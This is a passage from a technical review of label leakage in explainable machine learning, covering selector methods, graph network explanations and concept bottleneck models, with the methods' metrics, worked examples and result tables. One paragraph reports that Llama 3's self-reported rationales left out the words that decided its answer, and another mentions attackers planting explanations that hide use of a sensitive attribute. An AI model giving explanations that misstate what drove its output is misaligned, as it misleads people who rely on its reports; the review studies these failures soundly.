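Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on the digits and 50% on the X-rays, so L2X's selections were almost useless without the code. Part of the drop on the digits could instead come from the new predictor's training, which uses images with about half of their pixels and almost never a single pixel, unlike L2X's selections. But a background pixel gives any predictor little information about which of ten digits an image shows.

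Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, uses the same idea as the test. Its predictor learns from inputs with random parts hidden instead of from the selector's choices, so the two networks cannot learn a shared code.

Even so, EVAL-X can prefer a selection that encodes the label. It scores a selection by the average log probability that its predictor gives the true label, so higher is better. For the three coin flips, showing c together with the relevant flip scores −0.33, the best possible result. If the selector may show only one flip, the winning selection encodes the label by showing a or b depending on c, which scores −0.44. Always showing the same flip encodes nothing, but it scores lower, at −0.61 for a and −0.69 for c.

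Puli and colleagues observed this in practice. They built images from four patches, in which a color determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When they limited REAL-X to selecting one patch, it always selected the animal picture that set the label, never the color.

Their own test, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for encoding. The penalty is the mutual information between the label and the fact of selection, given the selected values, multiplied by a weight α. Without encoding, the exact score cannot fall below −0.69 when two classes are equally common, so a lower score is a warning. The table also includes ROAR, an older test that removes the selection and retrains a predictor on what is left. Higher scores are better throughout:

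| Selection | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Relevant animal only | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Position of the patch as a code | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR does not distinguish the complete selection from the one that hides the color. STRIPE-X does, but the result depends on α. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 because that value separated selections they already knew were encoding from selections they knew were not. With α at 10, the selection that hides the color would have scored about −0.64 and passed.

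They also applied the test to explanations generated by Llama 3, a language model. Each review described a day with one adjective and a movie with another, then ended with a remark that either left the adjectives as they were or swapped them. The researchers prompted the model for the sentiment about the movie and all the words it had used to determine it. Its selections scored −2.78. In more than 70% of reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the remark that determined which one applied. Llama 3 processed the whole review before answering, so it is not a select-then-predict model, but its list of words had the same gap as a selection that omits troponin.

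### Training against the code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* takes another approach. During training, it adds a third network that predicts the label from the parts the selector left out, and it rewards the selector when this network does badly. A selector that keeps only corner pixels would not earn this reward, because the third network could still predict the label from the whole animal.

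*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) trains a second selector to find similar-looking selections in texts of the opposite class. Periods and commas occur in both classes, so the second selector can easily imitate selections of punctuation, which makes punctuation a poor way to encode the class.

Liu and colleagues use a similar opponent, an attacker that searches for parts of a text that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor treats a period as positive, for example, the attacker can select a period from a negative review. They then train the predictor to give both classes equal probability on the attacker's selections. Attacks on beer reviews succeeded very often under ordinary training but only about half the time after this added training. This suggests that the original predictors had learned codes, but some attacks may have used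 real evidence, since a review can contain both praise and criticism.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on fragments that a selector had kept without regard to the label, each about a tenth of a review. It reached about 95% training accuracy, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But its accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so it may have memorized the training fragments.

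On hotel reviews about service, the correction raised agreement between the selected words and the words people marked from an F1 score of 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100. Accuracy was 97.5% before the correction and 97.0% after, so it could not be used to tell which selections were better. Agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The text experiments used a single seed.

### Filling the gaps

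A code based on positions works because the predictor can detect which inputs are missing. Most methods replace removed inputs with zeros or a special mark, and even one such gap can be informative. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café where all that matters about the temperature is whether it is above or below 20°C. The selector can drop the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a gap means "warm". This selects fewer inputs without making the predictions worse, so the training objective favors it.

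They call such an input a switch feature and prove that a selector can omit it throughout its most common range without losing accuracy. In simulations where the switch was positive half of the time, a selector could therefore omit it from half of its selections. INVASE marked the switch as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

Hide&Seek fills the gaps with random values. In the ideal version, the selector either keeps or removes each input, and the method draws the removed ones from their distribution given the kept ones:

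x̂ ~ p(X_removed | x_kept)

With the cat and dog photographs, the predictor would receive a complete, realistic picture in which only one corner pixel is sure to match the original. Nothing marks that pixel as different from the rest. Its color is unrelated to the animal, so the new picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the predictor can only guess.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that this works in general. If the kept values follow their usual distribution and the new ones follow their distribution given the kept ones, the filled-in input has the same distribution as a real one, so they conclude that the ideal version makes leakage impossible. But the kept values follow their usual distribution only if the choice of positions does not depend on the values, and a selector looks at the values to choose positions. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that the selection is a function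 of the data in an appendix on another way of drawing replacements.

A counterexample of this reference's own shows why this matters. Suppose the input is 100 fair coin flips unrelated to the label, plus one value that equals the label. For a cat, the selector keeps the flips that came up heads, and for a dog, it keeps those that came up tails. It removes everything else, including the value that equals the label, and the method redraws the removed values correctly. The predictor then receives about 75 heads for a cat and 25 for a dog, so it can tell them apart even though the original flips are unrelated to the label. Redrawing the removed values does not prevent this code, but a penalty on the number of selected inputs would discourage it, because it keeps about 50 inputs where one would be enough.

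The version that Ellinson and colleagues trained also differs from the ideal in two ways. First, it blends each input with its replacement instead of keeping or removing it:

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂

The mask m lies between 0 and 1, and an input counts as important if its mask is above 0.5. If an input is always 0 or 1 and its mask is 0.1, the blend is 0 or 0.9 when the original is 0, and 0.1 or 1 when the original is 1. A predictor can therefore recover the input's value exactly, even though the input counts as unimportant. Blending hides more of a continuous input, but some of the original still gets through unless the mask is exactly zero, so there is no longer a guarantee that unselected input cannot contribute.

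Second, the method draws each replacement from that input's overall distribution, ignoring the other inputs. A customer's May bill may then be far out of line with the April and June bills, which could reveal the replacement. Ellinson and colleagues reply that to detect this, a predictor would have to learn how all the inputs normally vary together, which is much harder than recognizing a zero. Their results support this for switch features. Hide&Seek marked the switch as important more than 99.4% of the time on average, even when every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.9. This check would not detect codes that leave the switch in the selection.

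Correlation did cause other problems. On credit card records with artificial labels, Hide&Seek identified the relevant inputs better than INVASE in all three tasks with a switch, with F1 scores of 74, 81 and 71 against 57, 74 and 62. But in one task without a switch, it scored 67 while INVASE scored 100. In the independent-input simulations, replacements designed to respect the relationships between inputs did not help, and on one task they reduced the share of relevant inputs found from 98% to 89%.

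### Selected parts of a graph

Graph networks work on nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor keeps part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that part. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues work out which parts the usual training objectives favor (*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, 2025). They assume perfect accuracy, an extractor that either keeps or removes each edge, and a classifier that would also label every complete graph correctly. Under these assumptions, the best solution keeps the smallest part that gets the same label as the whole graph. They call this part a trivial explanation.

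A trivial explanation can be uninformative even without any code. For example, one rule might require at least one edge somewhere in the graph, and another might require every node to have an edge. When a graph satisfies both, any single edge is a trivial explanation under either rule, so one cannot tell from it which rule the network uses. When a graph breaks the second rule, the explanation may even select the wrong node. If only two of three nodes share an edge, the rule fails because of the third node. But the extractor may keep one of the other two instead, because each would also have no edge if it were alone.

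Researchers often judge such selections by their sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is high if the prediction stays the same when they alter the rest of the graph, and necessity is high if the prediction changes when they alter the selection. Under the first rule, a single edge in a graph with many edges is fully sufficient but has zero necessity, because removing it leaves the others in place. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues therefore give it zero faithfulness. This seems too harsh, because the edge is enough for the prediction. But the edge would still mislead someone who wanted to know what to remove to change the prediction.

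Trivial explanations work best when the label depends on whether the graph contains a pattern, such as a particular group of atoms. Adding other parts of the graph cannot remove the pattern, so the selection stays sufficient. A selection can stop being sufficient when the label depends on whether every node has an edge. In a triangle, one edge on its own satisfies the rule, but adding the third node without its edges breaks it. The selection needs two edges to stay sufficient.

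*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selections can also be entirely unrelated to how the network infers its labels. Many self-explaining graph networks can produce such selections and still reach the optimum of their training objective. An attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but Azzolin and colleagues found that they also arise without an attacker. Most measures of faithfulness can miss them, so the paper proposes a new measure, which detected both the planted selections and those that arose without an attacker.

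Such measures may also run the model on a selected part that, on its own, looks unlike any graph from training. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) reduces this problem by making random edits to the original graph. To measure sufficiency, it checks whether the prediction stays the same on larger parts of the graph that contain the selection.

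## Extra information inside concept scores

The selectors in the previous section could encode the answer in their choice of words. A concept bottleneck model instead scores every concept for every input and predicts the label from the scores alone. But a score such as 0.9 can contain information beyond whether the concept is present, and the label prediction can depend on that extra information.

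### Three ways to train the model

The model computes f(g(x)), where g is the concept predictor and f the label predictor. The training data give the true concepts c and the true label y for each input. Koh and colleagues trained such models in three ways:

- Independent: train g to predict c from x, and separately train f to predict y from the true concepts.
- Sequential: train g first, then train f to predict y from the scores g(x).
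- Joint: train both at once by minimizing λ · (concept error) + (label error).

A larger λ puts more weight on the concepts. At λ = 0, joint training produces an ordinary network whose "concepts" can be anything.

Suppose every bird in a collection has black wings, and half are in class A and half in class B. A network gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 for every bird in class A and 0.7 for every bird in class B. A threshold of 0.5 gives every bird the same correct label, which contains 0 bits of information about the class. The score itself contains 1 bit because it identifies the class.

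Whether the label predictor uses this bit depends on how it is trained. In independent training, f receives only the true concept values, which are always 1 here, so it can't learn what a score of 0.7 stands for. In sequential training, f receives the scores and can learn that anything above 0.8 means class A. In joint training, the label error also changes g, so training can widen the gap between the classes' scores or create one.

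Class information can leak into a concept score even when the concept is trained well. Suppose 90% of class A and 70% of class B have black wings. The photographs don't show the wings, but they show enough of the rest of the bird to identify its class. The best estimate of the probability of black wings is then 0.9 for class A and 0.7 for class B. The true concept gives only about 0.05 bits of information about the class, while this perfectly calibrated score gives 1 bit.

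### What makes leakage worse

Margeloiu and colleagues and Mahinpei and colleagues described the problem in 2021, as did Havasi and colleagues in 2022. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), all three groups found leakage where the input reveals something about the label that the true concepts do not. Later papers disagree on whether Mahinpei and colleagues showed that joint training leaks more than sequential training. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) cites their work as showing that it does, while *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that the two leak to a similar degree.

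Parisini and colleagues ran their own experiments on three synthetic datasets, the bird photographs and a set of skin lesion images. They found four conditions that increase leakage in jointly trained models.

The first is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose but leveled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, models often learned the label poorly or their leakage rose again.

Scores between 0 and 1 leaked less information than logits, the unbounded numbers from which a network computes such scores. Both forms can carry more information than is needed to record a concept that is only ever present or absent.

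Third, the concept set may be incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If no concept covers this, joint training can encode any information about it in the tumor grade score. When they removed concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

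The last condition is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of true yes-or-no values can separate these cases with a single cutoff, but a weighted sum of distorted scores can:

| Concepts present | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 and 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Second only | 0.45 and 1 | 1.45 |
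| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a cutoff of 1.3 on the sum gives the right label each time. In experiments with a linear label predictor, leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the true rule was nonlinear. Designers often choose a linear predictor because its weights are easy to interpret, but that choice can make the concept scores harder to interpret.

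### Concepts as vectors

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept much more room. For every input and concept, the network computes a vector v⁺ for "present", a vector v⁻ for "absent" and a probability p. The label predictor receives the mixture

p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

The concept labels directly supervise only p. The network computes v⁺ from the whole input, so v⁺ can differ between two birds that both have black wings, even when p is 1 for each. The label predictor then receives a different vector for each bird, although a reader sees the same probability for both.

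The accuracy of these models depends little on their concepts. Parisini and colleagues note that removing up to 90% of the concepts from the bird data left accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own experiments, accuracy tracked how much information the vectors contained about the label rather than concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in ordinary bottleneck models, but here it made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own.

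They also note that training sometimes replaces p with the true value, so that the model will respond well when people correct its concepts. This rewards the network for putting information about the label into whichever vector the true value selects. On two of the five datasets, the selected vectors did contain more information about the label than the others. A correction can then improve the prediction partly because it switches to a vector that has more information about the label.

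### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two measures by comparing learned scores with true concepts. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a score ĉᵢ gives about the label, as a share of the total uncertainty H(y) about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the example where every bird has black wings, this is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores give about each other:

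ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

It is positive if, for example, the score for a yellow beak is slightly higher whenever the wings are black, although the two traits are unrelated in the birds. The subtraction matters because real traits often occur together. Both measures are averages over all concepts or pairs. To estimate the information terms, Parisini and colleagues use a method based on the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbors. The method's errors depend on the number of dimensions, so they do not subtract values for true concepts from values for vectors. They only compare concept embedding models with one another.

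To see whether the measures predict behavior, they replaced all of a model's scores with the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start. A large shortfall means that the model relies on information the true concepts do not contain. Although two models both predicted every concept and label correctly on images of simple shapes, the shortfall was zero for the model with λ at 0.1 and 67 percentage points for the one with λ at 0.01.

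Across eight settings, the leakage measures correlated with the shortfall as follows. The table includes an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which trains a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one from the other's score:

| Measure | Correlation with the shortfall | Settings with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts-task leakage | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 of 8 |
| Interconcept leakage | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 of 8 |
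| Oracle impurity score | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 of 8 |

Parisini and colleagues' claim that their measures outperform the older one on all datasets is true of concepts-task leakage but not of interconcept leakage, which had a slightly lower correlation than the older measure in three settings. On the skin lesion dataset, concepts-task leakage had a correlation of 0.49, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models.

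Because the measures are computed on one score or one pair at a time, they can miss information encoded across several scores. In an example constructed for this reference, two concepts are each present in half of the images, independently of each other and of the class. A concept scores 0.7 or 0.9 when present and 0.1 or 0.3 when absent. An irrelevant detail, such as the lighting, determines whether the first concept gets the higher or lower of its two possible scores. In class A, the second concept gets its higher score when the first does, and its lower score otherwise. In class B, this is reversed. Neither score alone gives any information about the class, and the scores are independent of each other, so both measures are zero even though the two scores together identify the class.

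Makonnen and colleagues use a measure that would detect this code, the information that all the scores together give about the label once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The researchers estimate the leaked information by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores, then comparing how well the two predict the label. In simulations, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage. But the estimates also varied with the type of classifier, and some were negative, even though the true quantity cannot be negative.

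### Near-zero leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' measures to four architectures. The task was to classify small images of fictional robots into two types. The robots had ten kinds of feet, but the training data and the concept set covered only six, so the concepts were incomplete.

Two of the architectures were an ordinary bottleneck and a concept embedding model. The third was a probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. The fourth was an energy-based model, which trains concept detection and label prediction together on a shared encoding of the image. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether the models needed more than a yes or a no from each concept. They took each model's own predictions, rounded them to present or absent, and entered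 the result as if a person had supplied it:

| Architecture | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage values come from a single seed, so small differences between them mean little. The accuracy changes are averages over ten seeds and cover the robots whose predicted type was most likely to change.

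The energy-based model scores by far the lowest of the four on the leakage measures. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to the model skipping the concepts and predicting the type of robot straight from the image. Storing extra information in the concept scores would therefore not improve its predictions. The model resembles the multi-task network at the start of this reference, which prints "black wings, crow" with no connection between the two. Even if the concept scores contain only the information their labels describe, they do not explain the prediction.

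Rounding lowered the energy-based model's accuracy only because entering a concept value makes the model switch to predicting from its concepts. The drop was much larger, 40 to 45 points, with three automatically labeled concept sets. In those cases, the concepts could not have produced the predictions that the model made from the image.

Using images of simple shapes, Almudévar and colleagues measured how much information about attributes outside the concept set was in a model's internal representation, rather than in its concept scores. The energy-based model's representation removed 47% of the uncertainty about these attributes, about the same as the 46% for a network without concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only for a model whose label prediction depends on its concept scores.

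In the ordinary bottleneck, by contrast, the scores held some extra information but rounding them changed nothing, so the label predictor apparently did not use that information. Skirzyński and colleagues trained this predictor on true concepts, which fits the result.

With automatic concept labels, they used a different version of the ordinary bottleneck, and rounding its scores lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. They conclude that this bottleneck relied on leakage. Some of the drop may have another cause, because rounding in this version replaces a score with a value at one end of its usual range, and the resulting combinations of scores may be unlike any in training.

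### Why random concepts can work

Collecting true concept labels is expensive, so many recent models compute their concept scores with CLIP, a network that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. An image's score for "has whiskers" is the similarity between the image's list and the phrase's list. A linear layer then predicts the image's class from these scores.

Such a model can be accurate even if the phrases have nothing to do with the task. Suppose CLIP described each image with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the image showed a cat whenever z₁ was positive. Let the concepts be "teapot", with a score of z₁ + z₂, and "Tuesday", with a score of z₁ − z₂. The two scores add up to 2z₁, so the model can use them to identify every cat.

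*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) states the general result as a proposition. Suppose each image is represented by d numbers, and a linear classifier can separate the classes using them. If the number of random concepts is proportional to d, then with high probability a linear classifier can also separate the classes using the concept scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the original numbers, so a linear layer can recover those numbers exactly from d independent scores.

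*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network's internal values vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts are generally enough to reconstruct them exactly, even when m is much smaller than d.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and Paschke's model reached 89.2% accuracy using 60 phrases drawn at random from a dictionary. Two methods that used 60 meaningful concepts reached 90.9% and 91.2%, and a classifier that used all 512 of CLIP's numbers directly reached 94.6%. Meaningful concepts made more difference for the 200 bird species, where accuracy was 52.2% with 400 random phrases and 65.1% with 400 meaningful ones.

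Accuracy therefore shows that the scores retain enough information to predict the label, but not that this information matches the concept names. Beating random concepts is better evidence, since it means the choice of phrases helped. Even then, individual concepts may be irrelevant. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, a model recognized a cat using concepts that included "side doors" and "vehicle body paint".

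### Concepts that do not measure what they name

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the names directly. They studied models that add concepts to an existing network after its training, and used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, so that the true concepts were known exactly. There were 36 classes. They compared the usual learned label predictor with a fixed rule that is correct whenever the concepts are correct:

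| Concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy on the task | Accuracy with learned predictor | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, images that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor always reached 100% because it could adapt to whatever the scores measured. The fixed rule treats each score as a measure of the concept it is named after, and its accuracy with the object detector's labels was barely above the 3% expected from guessing. A concept accuracy of 85% is weak evidence that a detector works well, because most concepts are absent from any one of these images, so a detector that usually reports "absent" is usually right.

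Random errors did little damage because they average out. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the average label is 0.75 for a present concept and 0.25 for an absent one, still on the correct sides of 0.5. Systematic errors don't average out, so if the labels add "boat" to every picture of water, the model learns a boat concept that responds to water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept scores "unfaithful" when they don't match the true concepts on the task, and report that unfaithfulness and leakage can each occur without the other. The hidden wings show leakage alone, because the scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are the best possible estimates but still reveal the class. A "black wings" score that measured the photograph's brightness would be unfaithful, but it would leak nothing about the label if brightness were unrelated to the class. A low leakage score therefore does not show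 that a concept is correct.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to apply a threshold to each concept score and pass only yes or no to the label predictor. This removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but it also removes legitimate uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes".

Researchers disagree on whether thresholds eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues say they do, by definition, when the concept detector and label predictor are trained independently. Makonnen and colleagues report Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that thresholded concepts still leak, though less. The difference may come from how the label predictor is trained. If a detector misses the black wings on every bird in class B, its yes-or-no outputs identify the class. A label predictor trained on those outputs would learn to use this, while one trained on the true concepts would not.

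Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow leakage but confine it to marked places in a decision tree. They first grow a tree from the true yes-or-no concepts. Each leaf then contains cases that these concepts could not divide further. Next they try to split each leaf again using the soft scores of the concepts on its path, with the same minimum number of cases per leaf as before. If a split succeeds, they attribute it to extra information in the scores, and measure the leakage as the resulting drop in uncertainty:

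leakage ≈ H(y in the leaf) − average H(y in the two new leaves)

The average weights each new leaf by its number of cases. A leaf with 50 birds from each of two classes has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If splitting it at a "black wings" score of 0.8 separates the classes perfectly, the leakage is 1 bit. A reader can see which predictions depend on such splits, but "a black wings score above 0.8" does not explain what distinguishes the two classes. Searching many cutoffs will also reduce uncertainty slightly by chance, so a small drop on the training data is weak evidence of leakage.

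A third approach limits how many concepts each prediction can use. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree, where the first step might separate animals from vehicles and a later one cats from dogs. Each step has its own concepts, and a cat's prediction depends mainly on those along its path. With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, a class used about 7 instead of 57, and accuracy was 91.6%, slightly higher than without a tree. With random concepts, accuracy fell to 76.5%, compared with 89.2% without a tree.

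Their proposition explains this gap. Each of the m branching points needs its own supply of random concepts, so the total must be proportional to m times d. But the tree only raises the number of random concepts that a model needs. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random concepts as the whole model without a tree, the two models were about equally accurate. Deeper trees also lower accuracy if the total number of concepts stays fixed, because each step has fewer concepts and errors accumulate along the path. The tree also does not guarantee that the concepts a model uses are present in the image. The model used "orange streaks" to identify a belted kingfisher that had none in the photograph.

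Almudévar and colleagues instead train the scores to hold nothing beyond their concepts. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a third term to the usual loss:

loss = −log q(y | z) − β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) + γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

Here z is the list of scores. The first term penalizes wrong labels and the second penalizes wrong concepts. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart two distributions of each score are, one given the whole input and one given only the true concept. The divergence is zero when the input adds no information about the score beyond the true concept.

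In practice, the third term for a yes-or-no concept is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the score and its target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two birds with black wings therefore have the same target for that concept, whatever their species. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which hides small remaining differences. With this noise, a score whose average stays within 0.1 of its target can hold at most about 0.007 bits of extra information.

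Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some useful attributes out of the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these attributes the scores resolved, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck, an extension of the thresholded model in which each concept can depend on earlier ones, and the minimal bottleneck with its largest γ:

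| Data | Extra information: ordinary | Extra information: minimal | Label accuracy: ordinary | Label accuracy: thresholded | Label accuracy: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
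| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the concepts alone were enough for only 24% to 30% accuracy, so the ordinary model's near-perfect results depended mostly on leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is a result of predicting from the concepts alone, not a defect. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy fell by 3 points while the extra information hardly changed. They acknowledge that completely removing the extra information remains difficult for highly varied images.

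A model's predictions can depend heavily on leaked information even when the leakage value is close to zero. With a smaller γ on Shapes3D, the extra information was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%.

None of these remedies supplies the missing concepts. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate, unnamed variable to hold whatever else is needed to predict the label. The named scores could then stay free of extra information without the loss of accuracy, but part of the prediction would bypass them.

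## Paths around the concepts

A model that predicts from concepts alone can be no more accurate than the concepts allow. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of crow and raven photographs, and every concept on the list takes the same value for both species. If each score carries information only about its named concept, the model has to guess between the two species, even if it recognizes every concept perfectly. It lacks I(Y; X | C), the information that the photograph X gives about the species Y beyond what the concepts C give.

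Restricting a model to its named concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows this on the bird photographs. With only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, a bottleneck whose label predictor learned from true concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that also had 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. Designers rarely know in advance which concepts a task needs, and labeling them is expensive, so the missing ones are hard to add. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that models with automatically discovered concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

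Many designers therefore add a side channel, a second path that carries information from the input to the label predictor without passing through the named concepts.

### Forms of side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write all such models in one form:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

One network predicts the concepts c, another predicts the side channel z, and the label predictor combines them. The sum runs over all values of c and z. The designs differ mainly in what z is:

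- In a hybrid model, z is a list of unnamed numbers that sits beside the concept scores.
- In a residual version for networks that already exist, z is a single score, which the model adds to the score from the concepts.
- In a concept embedding model, z is the pair of vectors for each concept.
- In a rule-based model, z picks one logical rule from a learned set, or writes a new rule for each input, and the model applies this rule to the concepts.

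The network that supplies the rule in a rule-based model is as opaque as any other, although these models look the most transparent because a person can read both the concepts and the rule. Debot and Marra describe an input with five concepts, all present, for which the rule "true if all five are present" gives the right label. The rules "true if the first is present" and "always true" would give the same label. If the network supplies "always true", the prediction comes entirely from the side channel and not from the concepts.

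### Measuring reliance on the channel

To measure how much a model relies on its side channel, Debot and Marra run it in two modes. The default mode uses the channel normally. The bottleneck mode replaces z with a value or distribution that is the same for every input, so that only the concepts differ between inputs. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both modes predict the same label. A high score means the channel seldom changes the prediction.

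Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. The first was to predict attributes such as "young" from other attributes of celebrity faces, which are not sufficient for the task. The second was to add two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as a concept, so the concepts fully determine the answer. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks, so they used the channel even when the concepts were sufficient.

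Debot and Marra then added a penalty on the difference between the two modes' predictions. On the digits, models with a neural network as label predictor could then add accurately while hardly using the channel. Models with a linear label predictor were accurate only when they depended on the channel. A linear predictor scores each possible total separately, and for most totals no weighted sum of the digit concepts with a single cutoff can tell that total from all the others. In such a model, the channel supplies combinations of concepts that the linear layer cannot compute. A low score therefore doesn't show that concepts are missing, since the label predictor may be too weak to use the ones it has.

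On the faces, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed values without the penalty, but to concepts such as gray hair with it.

The comparison somewhat favors the penalized models because they learned their replacement for z during training, while the others mostly received the channel's average value over the training data. That average may be unlike any value the label predictor has encountered, so predictions could change for reasons unrelated to how much the model normally relies on z. The score also depends on how common each class is. If a model ignores its concepts entirely and predicts "young" for 90% of faces, its bottleneck mode might predict "young" for all of them, and the score would be 0.9.

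An older measure, the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues, compares how much information the concepts alone give about the label with how much the concepts and the input give together. It cannot detect a channel that duplicates the information in the concepts. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear layer that puts zero weight on every concept and all its weight on one unnamed value, which a network computes from the same information. The completeness score is then perfect, but inspecting the weights reveals only that the prediction depends on something unnamed.

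### When correcting a concept causes an error

A person can replace a concept's wrong value with the true one and have the model predict again. This is called concept correction, and it is one of the main reasons for building concept models. For example, a radiologist who notices bone spurs on an x-ray can enter that fact directly, which would be impossible by editing pixels.

With a side channel, a true concept can make the output worse. Suppose the label equals a single concept, y = c, and the concept predictor is wrong in 10% of cases. Suppose also that the side channel holds a 1 in exactly those cases and a 0 otherwise. The label predictor learns to keep the predicted concept when the channel is 0 and reverse it when the channel is 1:

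| Share of cases | True concept | Predicted concept | Channel | Output | Output after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before anyone intervenes, the output is always right. Correcting the concept while the channel stays fixed makes the last two rows wrong, which raises the error rate from 0% to 10%. In training, a 1 in the channel always meant that the predicted concept was wrong, so the label predictor reverses the concept when the channel is 1. It still does this after a person has corrected the concept, even though the 1 is no longer accurate.

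Corrections can also have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga trained hybrid models with large side channels on the 22 bird concepts in the usual way, and supplying the true concepts did not raise their accuracy.

### Can leakage be benign?

Many researchers conclude that designers should remove leakage wherever they can. If a score holds hidden information, overwriting the score may destroy that information, so nobody can predict what a correction will do. The displayed concepts also no longer account for the output, and the hidden information may be a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

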